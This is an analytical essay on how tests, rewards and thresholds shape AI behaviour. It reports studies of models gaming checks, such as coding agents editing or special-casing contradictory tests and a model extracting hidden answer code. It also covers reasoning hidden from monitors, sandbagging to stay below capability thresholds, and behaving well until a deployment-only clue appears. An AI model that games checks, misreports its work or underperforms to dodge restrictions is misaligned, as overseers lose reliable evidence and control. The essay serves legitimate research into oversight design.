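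Another objection is that almost all these models assume the overseer knows every action available to the agent, which rules out harmful actions that nobody foresaw. An economist could add a harmful action that the overseer has overlooked, but the harm would then follow directly from that addition. The disagreement is over whether developers will overlook such actions, and no contract model can settle that. Economists have also rarely studied overseers who are less capable than their agents.

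Whether contracts with AI systems can be enforced is also disputed. Stuart Armstrong, another safety researcher, objected to Hanson that the models assume they can be. One reply is that people would stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to a contract, but this is persuasive only if they would notice the breaches in time. More optimistically, developers can copy an AI system cheaply, and competition between near-identical agents should keep rents low.

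The objections are strongest against using these models to predict how much harm AI systems will do, and weaker against the narrower use of working out what a given test rewards. The three-policy example requires no estimate of rents or assumptions about courts. It does depend on knowing the agent's options, and the fourth response shows exactly where. *Friend or Foe* (2025) notes that economists have only recently begun to build models specifically for AI.

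Bergemann and colleagues consider a developer that evaluates a model before deciding which actions to permit. The model can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. If more capable models are also better aligned, the developer can give wider permissions to models that demonstrate more ability, and in their example it does as well as if it knew everything. If more capable models are worse aligned, the developer would want to restrict them more, but they would then underperform to avoid the restrictions. The developer can do no better than permit the same actions for every model, so the evaluation is useless.

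### Tests that look like the real task

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study an overseer with even fewer instruments, who can't pay, punish or restrict the agent and can only decide whether to deploy it. Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* described the paper as an encouraging sign that optimal contracts tend to make successful alignment more likely. The paper's result depends on the overseer making the tests look identical to the real task and erasing the agent's memory between them, which no employer could do to a worker.

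An aligned agent wants to take the good action. A misaligned one gets R from taking the bad action after deployment and −1 from taking the good one. The overseer gets G from a good action and −1 from a bad one, and everyone gets zero if there is no deployment. If the agent could recognise a test, a misaligned one would behave well until deployment, and testing would be worthless. When it can't, it has to choose a single probability p of behaving well that applies to tests and deployment alike. If the overseer deploys only after N good results out of N, the misaligned agent expects

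pᴺ[(1 − p)R − p],

which is highest at p = [N/(N + 1)] · [R/(R + 1)]. Always behaving well would gain it nothing, because it would then behave well after deployment too.

The table takes R = G = 1 and an even chance that the agent is misaligned.

| Tests | Chance of good behaviour each time | Chance that a misaligned agent passes | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.438 |
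| 3 | 0.375 | 5.3% | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.04% | 0.500 |

An overseer who could identify every misaligned agent would get 0.5, so ten tests are practically enough. Chen and colleagues call this screening.

If the misaligned agent wants deployment badly enough, the overseer can do better by deploying it. Suppose R is 9 and G is still 1. The agent would now accept deployment even if it had to behave well almost 90% of the time. The overseer runs many tests and sets the pass mark slightly below 90% good results. A misaligned agent behaves just well enough to pass, and it behaves equally well in deployment because it can't tell when deployment comes. The overseer gets close to 0.8 from deploying it, and 0.9 on average across both types. The lenient pass mark is best because a bad action harms the overseer no more than a good one benefits it. If G is below 1/9, the overseer should insist on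 a perfect record.

The lenient mark requires commitment from the overseer. Without commitment, the overseer can still screen out misaligned agents but can't profit from deploying them. If it could profit from deploying an agent it knew to be misaligned, it would always deploy that agent, and the agent would stop behaving well. An overseer who can't erase the agent's memory could keep the agent uncertain by running a random number of tests, but this also requires commitment.

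Screening can work even when tests are imperfectly disguised as deployment. Chen and colleagues prove that it becomes perfect as the number of tests grows, as long as every clue the agent might see in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum probability. The result fails if some clues appear only in deployment. Suppose 5% of real tasks contain such a clue. A misaligned agent with R above 19 would rather pass every test, behave well in the other 95% of real tasks and take the bad action when it sees the clue than stay undeployed. Adding tests doesn't change this. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) finds that adding tests can also leave the chance of detection unchanged in a related model.

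Much current testing assumes that AI agents can't distinguish a simulation from the real world. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that checking agents in simulated environments before deployment works only if this is true. Developers can erase a model's memory by starting a new copy, but it is much harder to build a test that contains everything a real task might.

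## Pass-or-fail rewards that the trained model can affect

An overseer can test a finished model to decide whether to deploy it. When a check is used in training, the training algorithm changes the model so that it passes more often. Many of these checks supply verifiable rewards, which a program computes by a fixed rule. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most familiar kinds. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a known one. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code against unit tests, each of which checks the output for a particular input. The usual coding reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

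### How a check changes the model

One common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 16 of them, and the program scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets no passes in 85% of its groups.

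Now suppose that 15 honest attempts fail and the sixteenth passes because the model tampered with the check. The tampered answer has an advantage of 3.9, and each honest one has an advantage of −0.26. Training therefore reinforces tampering on a problem that would have provided no training signal if all 16 attempts had failed.

How much the model can affect the check depends on the task. With answer matching, the model usually controls only the text of its answer. It can guess, or work backwards from clues in the question, but it can't change the reference answer. Unit tests are more exposed because the model's code runs alongside them, and an agent with access to the files may be able to edit the tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an agent might also alter tools, logs and the channels the overseer uses to observe it.

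### Why a fixed check can be safer than a learned score

The main alternative to a fixed check is a preference model, a second neural network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. Its scores are least reliable for answers unlike the ones people compared. Training favors high-scoring answers, including some that score highly only because the preference model is wrong about them.

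Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, state that verifiable rewards allow much longer optimisation than preference models. They cite earlier work for this and do not compare the two themselves, but their experiments show what goes wrong with preference models. Using a preference model as the only reward, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling replies and, in a separate run, on short stories. In both runs the reward kept rising, but the score on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic".

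A program that compares final answers gives no credit for a response's opening word. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that sparse rewards, which arrive only at the end of a task, are harder to exploit because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. Each component that a developer adds to guide the model gives it something new to exploit.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to criticise answers, with an extra reward for criticisms that resembled those of human critics. When the extra reward measured how many of the human critics' points the model covered, the model wrote far too many criticisms. A measure that also took irrelevant points into account worked for longer, but eventually the model repeated the same criticism over and over. The extra reward then rose while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

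However, having only two values doesn't make a reward component safe. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers added a fixed bonus to a learned score whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The models ended up collecting this two-valued bonus almost every time. Answer matching is harder to exploit because a correct answer is much more closely tied to the work the developer wants.

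Wang and colleagues' "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" attributes reward hacking to the compression of complex human aims into simple scores, including pass-or-fail checks. A check on the final answer gives a valid proof and an invented argument the same reward if their answers match, but training doesn't necessarily favour the invented argument. If careful reasoning reaches the right answer 60% of the time and a shortcut 30% of the time, rewarding correct answers still favours careful reasoning. The shortcut becomes a problem when it passes more often than careful reasoning, or when it passes about as often and the developer also rewards short answers.

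### When a pass is evidence of tampering

Suppose honest work passes a check 60% of the time and tampering passes it 95% of the time. If a pass earns a reward of b, honest work earns 0.6b on average and tampering earns 0.95b. A larger reward only widens the gap. A pass is about 1.58 times as likely under tampering as under honest work (0.95/0.6), so it is evidence against honest work.

A failure is evidence of honest work, since it is only one eighth as likely under tampering. A developer could reward failures for this reason, but a model can also fail on purpose. Let w_P be the reward for a pass and w_F the reward for a failure. On average, honest work earns more than tampering only if w_F > w_P, and more than deliberate failure only if w_P > w_F, so no pair of rewards can meet both conditions.

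Finer grades from the same check don't solve the problem either. Suppose honest work passes fully 60% of the time and produces partly correct code another 30% of the time. If the check gives half credit for partly correct code, honest work averages 0.75, but tampering still averages 0.95. If the developer gave full credit for partly correct code instead, honest work would average 0.90, which is still less than tampering, and the model would no longer have a reason to finish the job.

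Under GRPO, partial credit may not weaken the push towards tampering. If 15 honest attempts each score 0.5 and one tampered attempt scores 1, the tampered attempt has an advantage of 3.9, the same as if the honest attempts had scored 0. Partial credit halves the difference in reward, but it also halves the standard deviation that the algorithm divides by.

### How good an audit has to be

The developer could add an independent audit that examines passes and gives no reward where it finds tampering. If the audit catches a share a of tampered passes, tampering averages 0.95(1 − a). Honest work does better when

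0.95(1 − a) < 0.6, or a > 1 − 0.6/0.95 ≈ 36.8%.

This ignores any difference in effort between honest work and tampering. If the developer penalises long answers and the penalty is 0.1 larger for honest work than for tampering, the audit has to catch 47.4% of tampering.

Scores in training have no lower limit, so the developer can also punish tampering. The table shows how the required catch rate depends on task difficulty and on whether a caught pass scores 0 or −1. In every case, tampering passes 95% of the time.

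| Honest work passes | Catch rate needed if caught passes score 0 | Catch rate needed if caught passes score −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 36.8% | 18.4% |
| 30% | 68.4% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 47.4% |

An audit that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be useless for hard ones. If the audit wrongly flags 10% of honest passes, the required catch rate on the 60% task rises from 36.8% to 43.2% without the penalty, and from 18.4% to 24.7% with it. A heavier penalty reduces the required catch rate but punishes wrongly flagged honest work more severely.

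The catch rate has to stay high throughout training, but the training itself may lower it. Baker and co-authors, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that lightly penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning sometimes helped, but heavy penalties led models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking reasoning. If the audit relies on reading that reasoning, rewarding the model for passing the audit could make the audit worse.

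A signal that the model cannot affect can work even if it is coarse and quite inaccurate. Suppose a separate reviewer approves or rejects the finished work and is right 70% of the time, whether the work is good or bad. If honest work is good 60% of the time, the reviewer approves it with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If tampered work is never good, the reviewer approves it 30% of the time, so rewarding approval favours honest work. The developer needs more data to average out the reviewer's mistakes, and the method works only if the model does not learn to mislead the reviewer.

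### Coding agents and impossible tests

Measuring how often models exploit tests is hard because a pass gained by cheating can look like an honest one. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making honest passes impossible. They took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the specification. In one version they altered a single expected result, and in the other they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any pass counted as cheating. The models could read and edit the test files and had up to ten attempts.

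GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which uses short programming problems. Some models cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 sometimes edited tests too, but they also wrote code that recognised a particular test or gave misleading results when the test compared outputs.

The rates also depended heavily on the conditions:

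| Change in conditions | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop and report bad tests | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts with feedback, not one | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

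Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but it also made the models worse at the original tasks. With contradictory tests, the drop in cheating is almost inevitable, since a model can't fit its code to a wrong answer it has never seen. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped models from editing the test files, but models could still write code to fit the tests.

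Zhong and colleagues also asked language models to detect the cheating. The models caught 86–89% of it on the short problems and 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Both ranges are above the 36.8% needed in the example, but there honest work passes 60% of the time. If tampering passes 95% of the time, a monitor that catches 42% of it is good enough only where honest work passes more than 55% of the time, and one that catches 65% is good enough only where honest work passes more than 33% of the time. Auditing only half the passes would halve the catch rate.

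Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used the same idea with more recent models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told each model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheated by editing the tests | Cheated but explained the conflict clearly |
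|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |

Ozer and Nti preregistered the analysis of the first five models and added the last two afterwards. In 97% of the cheating attempts, the model's reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict. A note that a human auditor would review every file change had no statistically significant effect on cheating in the preregistered analysis, after correction for multiple tests. In exploratory comparisons, cheating fell with the note from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, but hardly changed for the other models that cheated.

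When Ozer and Nti told the seven models that the specification took priority and that they could report a conflict, none of them cheated in 280 further attempts. Much of the earlier cheating may reflect unclear instructions about which of two conflicting demands to meet. Kimi K3 also usually told the user what it had done. But if the reward still depends on passing the bad test, training will reinforce any attempt in which the model ignores the instruction.

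### Shortcuts in games

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested whether models take shortcuts outside coding. They gave models text-based games and a simulated file system containing planted opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden solution or a bug in the game's code. A program recorded whether the model used them. Twelve models played 21 games, with five runs of three games each. Averaged over four kinds of cheating, the share of runs with at least one hack ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited a bug in 35% of runs and altered an opponent's instructions in 4%.

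In separate tests with five of the models, Roth and colleagues found that hacking generally increased as the games became harder. One would expect this from models that learned in training to take whatever route passes most often, though the games gave them no further training. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Models that remembered earlier games almost always hacked again after doing it once. Some of the counted hacks may have been innocent curiosity, because opening the hidden solution counts as a hack even if the model was only looking around.

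### Training on a flawed reward

The experiments with impossible tests and planted shortcuts measure how finished models behave, but can't show which rewards caused that behaviour. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's behaviour during training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 24,000 maths problems with a planted loophole, and measured its real ability on problems without one. The training reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The score on problems without the loophole peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

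Deng and colleagues prevented the collapse without changing the reward. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples, then restricted later updates to the directions in which that training had moved its parameters. After two passes through the data, the real score was between 0.51 and 0.53. This is a preliminary study of one small model, and the method requires clean examples, but it shows that a given amount of training on a flawed reward does not have to ruin a model.

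Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found similar problems with rewards that weren't pass-or-fail. They used small grid-based games in which the agent sees one running score and the researchers keep another that measures what they want. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares to collect points instead of completing laps. Training smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible score widened the gap between the two scores. Assigning credit to individual steps more precisely did not fix this, because the models settled on a locally rewarding strategy before they had found a better one.

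Reward hacking may also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and co-authors in which models that learned to exploit rewards went on to show more serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage and pretending to be aligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. If so, a harmless-looking loophole in a coding test could cause harm on tasks unrelated to coding. But Roth and colleagues found that a model's rate of one kind of hacking did not predict its rate of another, so comparing finished models does not clearly show a general strategy.

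### Binary against graded rewards

The usual argument for graded rewards is that they teach the model more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a binary reward to two plateaus separated by a cliff, and a graded reward to a slope the model can climb. A graded reward helps only if earning more of it brings the model closer to the developer's real goal. A binary reward is enough for the model to learn from when it already succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

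Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026). They trained three models on coding problems, rewarding either a full pass or the share of tests passed, and kept everything else the same. They used GRPO and, for one model, also RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of 403 new problems that the models solved.

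| Model and algorithm | One attempt, binary | One attempt, graded | Sixteen attempts, binary | Sixteen attempts, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The binary reward did slightly better in all four comparisons with sixteen attempts, but each gap was fewer than ten problems, so it is safer to conclude only that graded rewards did not help. With GRPO, graded rewards sped up early learning in the first model, but the advantage faded.

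To find out why the extra detail was of so little use, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which none of the model's sampled solutions passed every test, and had another language model sort the failures. In 318 of the problems, some solutions needed only small repairs while others took an unsuitable approach. In 116 of those 318, an unsuitable solution passed more tests than any repairable one. One brute-force solution passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. The graded reward therefore often pushed the model towards approaches that could never pass every test.

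This experiment measures how well the models learned to code but does not count tampering. *Echo-N1* (2025), which describes training a model for empathetic conversation, has the closest comparison of hacking itself. A preference model estimated the probability that each response was better than a reference answer, and the researchers used either that probability or a better-or-worse verdict as the reward. The verdict produced better results and delayed hacking but did not prevent it. This is evidence for rounding off an unreliable learned score, although the model had no test files to alter.

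No clean comparison of binary and graded rewards seems to exist for a check that the model can tamper with. One would require training copies of the same model on the same tasks with each type of reward, and counting tampering by a method that isn't used to compute the reward.

### Is coarseness to blame?

One could object that all these failures come from faulty checks, not coarse rewards. A test that contradicts its specification would be just as wrong if it gave marks out of ten. The clean comparison could settle this if it also varied whether the model had access to the check. If coarseness is the cause, switching to graded rewards should reduce tampering even when the model still has access. Protecting the check should reduce tampering even with binary rewards if access is the cause.

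The existing evidence mostly supports the objection. The agents in the grid games exploited a running score, and the counselling model exploited a continuous one. In the audit example, a binary verdict from an outside reviewer worked, while finer grades from the tampered check failed.

But coarseness does matter when it hides evidence of tampering that the model can't alter, such as a protected record of changes to the test files. The record's usefulness depends on how the model cheats. On one set of tasks in ImpossibleBench, more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder involved editing the tests, so such a record would have exposed most of it. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, only 27 of the 467 cheating attempts, or about 6%, involved editing the tests. The record would have missed the rest, in which the models changed their own code to fit the bad test. A developer who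 withheld the reward only for edited tests would also be training the model to cheat by fitting its code to bad tests.

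## Evaluations scored right or wrong, and thresholds with consequences

A model can affect a right-or-wrong score without tampering with the check, because it chooses whether to answer. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Admitting ignorance therefore scores the same as a confident mistake, which can do a user far more harm.

### Why guessing pays

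If the model's best answer is correct with probability p, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. A wrong guess scores the same as abstaining, just as an agent below a bonus cutoff loses nothing by gambling.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. They also trace the errors to the first stage of training, when models learn to imitate text in which some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once in that text, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but right-or-wrong tests reward it for guessing.

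Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 50 of the answers and would have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model guesses when it doesn't know, and the other abstains. The guesser gets 60 right and 40 wrong on average, while the abstainer gets 50 right and none wrong, so a right-or-wrong score ranks the guesser higher.

A penalty for errors can reverse this. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering is worthwhile when

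p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester sets the penalty for a wrong answer at L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 1, the guesser's score falls to 20 and the abstainer keeps its 50. Giving t points for abstaining and none for an error produces the same cutoff. The penalty is a fine. Limited liability rules out fines for many paid agents, but a tester can impose one freely.

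*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the ranking problem. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

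Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. The model answers each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives the share of questions each model got right and wrong, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
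|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard lowers accuracy for every model, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, it gives up 10 correct answers per 100 questions and avoids 19 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

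Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that the model can decide when to abstain. When they did this, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. But without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Knowing the penalty doesn't help a model much if it overestimates its chance of being right. The experiment didn't train any model on the new scores, and real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

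### Rewarding an honest estimate of confidence

Instead of fixing a cutoff, a developer can ask the model how confident it is and reward accurate estimates. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a stated confidence q. The reward is

1 − (q − 1)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward works out to

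p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when the model states its true confidence, and the first is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 and stating 100% scores 0.20.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the developer rewarded only accurate confidence, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. A logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence has a similar flaw, even with a point added for a correct answer. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would on average gain 0.5 from correct answers and lose 0.69 to the penalty, so it would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

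Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. They measured calibration error on these questions and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its share of correct answers.

| Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
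|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward almost eliminated calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar datasets, the error with the confidence reward was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Most of the evidence comes from this one small model.

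In this method, the check still has only two results, pass or fail. The extra detail comes from the model's own report of its confidence, which is useful because the reward makes honesty the model's best choice. The method doesn't protect the check itself, so a model that could tamper with it would earn the full reward by forcing a pass and claiming certainty.

### How a success is counted

A right-or-wrong score also doesn't show how the model succeeded, which can matter more than the score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts each task six times,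 and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Reviewers check suspicious runs and can change the scores.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

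A small example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs on one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 45% of runs, cheats in 25% and fails in 30%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length. Fitting this curve through the two success rates gives the horizons in the third column.

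| Runs with cheating count as | Success on 16-hour tasks | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 45% | 13 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 60% | 30 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 70% | 91 hours | Over 270 hours | – |

In the example, reclassifying a quarter of the long runs multiplies the horizon by seven. A higher success rate on long tasks flattens the curve, so it crosses 50% at a much longer task length, beyond the longest task in the data. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable for its task suite, and after it discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data for several important long tasks. It called none of its three estimates robust.

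Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model could do honestly, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives too high an estimate unless the model could have solved them all. The model's time horizon for honest work would therefore lie between the two estimates, apart from sampling error, if METR had caught all the cheating and the model behaved the same way in its other runs. But an overseer can learn very little from a range of 11 to more than 270 hours.

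The problem extends beyond one model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. The suite also has too few hard tasks. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the suite's hardest tasks.

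In November, METR updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but METR still has to decide how to count a run in which the model cheated.

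### When a low score is the better result

In most of the cases so far, the agent has benefited from a high score. But if a high score on a test of dangerous abilities leads to restrictions, a model that is better off without them gains by scoring low, as in the example from Bergemann and colleagues. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The model's developer can also gain from a low score, since restrictions may delay a release or reduce its value.

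Suppose a model faces restrictions if it answers at least 70 of 100 questions correctly, and it could get 74. It can avoid the restrictions by getting only five more wrong. Chance alone gives a score like this a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, so a score of 69 would not look suspicious. Restrictions that tightened gradually as scores rose would reduce the gain from a small drop in the score, but not from a large one.

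Failing on purpose is also usually easier than cheating to pass, since a capable model only has to recognise the test and give wrong answers. A high score is still good evidence of ability if the model didn't cheat, but a low score may mean that the model was either unable or unwilling to do better.

Evidence that models can underperform deliberately goes back several years. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) recounts experiments in which van der Weij and co-authors instructed leading models to do worse on selected tests. It also cites a 2024 study by Meinke and co-authors, who found that some models schemed without being instructed to, including by strategically underperforming. The models in these studies are no longer current. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a more recent experiment in which researchers told models what score to aim for on a test of general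 knowledge. Models that were better at following instructions and reasoning were more prone to lower their scores. This shows that models can underperform deliberately, but not how often current models do so to avoid restrictions.

Deliberate underperformance is difficult to detect if the evaluator sees only right and wrong answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a 2025 study that defeated an accuracy-based detection method. Another approach comes from clinical tests for feigned impairment. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-choice questions right by guessing. A score of 10 would be strong evidence that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them.

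*Below-Chance Blindness* tried this approach on small language models that had instructions to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer positions rather than avoid correct answers, and favouring positions does not push scores below chance in the same way. Even a perfect version of the method would miss the model that drops from 74 to 69, because 69 is far above chance. The pattern of chosen positions was unusual, but an evaluator who kept only the total score couldn't have seen it.

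### Coarse decisions and detailed records

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes tests of dangerous abilities as a common trigger for developers' safety plans. These plans set thresholds of ability and the precautions that follow when a model reaches them. The decision is coarse, but it is usually based on more than a single score.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet it, although none of the three time horizons was reliable. METR relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This was reasonable, but it depended partly on figures from the company whose model was being evaluated. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

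The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, includes another such assessment. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Its evidence included five tasks, such as competing to train a small language model quickly and rating conceptual arguments. METR states that it didn't check compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its assessment provides detailed outside evidence but no verdict on a threshold.

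A simple rule shows how an overseer can base a yes-or-no decision on detailed evidence. Let p now be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, H the harm from failing to restrict a model that has it, and C the cost of restricting one that doesn't. Restricting is better when

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H).

If the harm is nine times the cost, the overseer should restrict the model once p exceeds 10%. Suppose p is 50% before the test, and a model without the ability always scores low. If a model with the ability would score low 5% of the time, a low score reduces p to 4.8%, and the overseer can leave the model unrestricted. If sandbagging raises that 5% to 20%, a low score reduces p only to 16.7%, and the overseer should still restrict the model. In this example, a low score justifies leaving the model unrestricted only if a model with the ability would score low less than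 about 11% of the time.

Keeping the decision itself coarse lets staff and outsiders see whether a threshold requires action, and lets a developer commit to that action before it knows how much money a delay would cost. It also gives the developer less room to explain away an inconvenient result, much as a coarse report helped the overseer who could not commit to using fine detail well.

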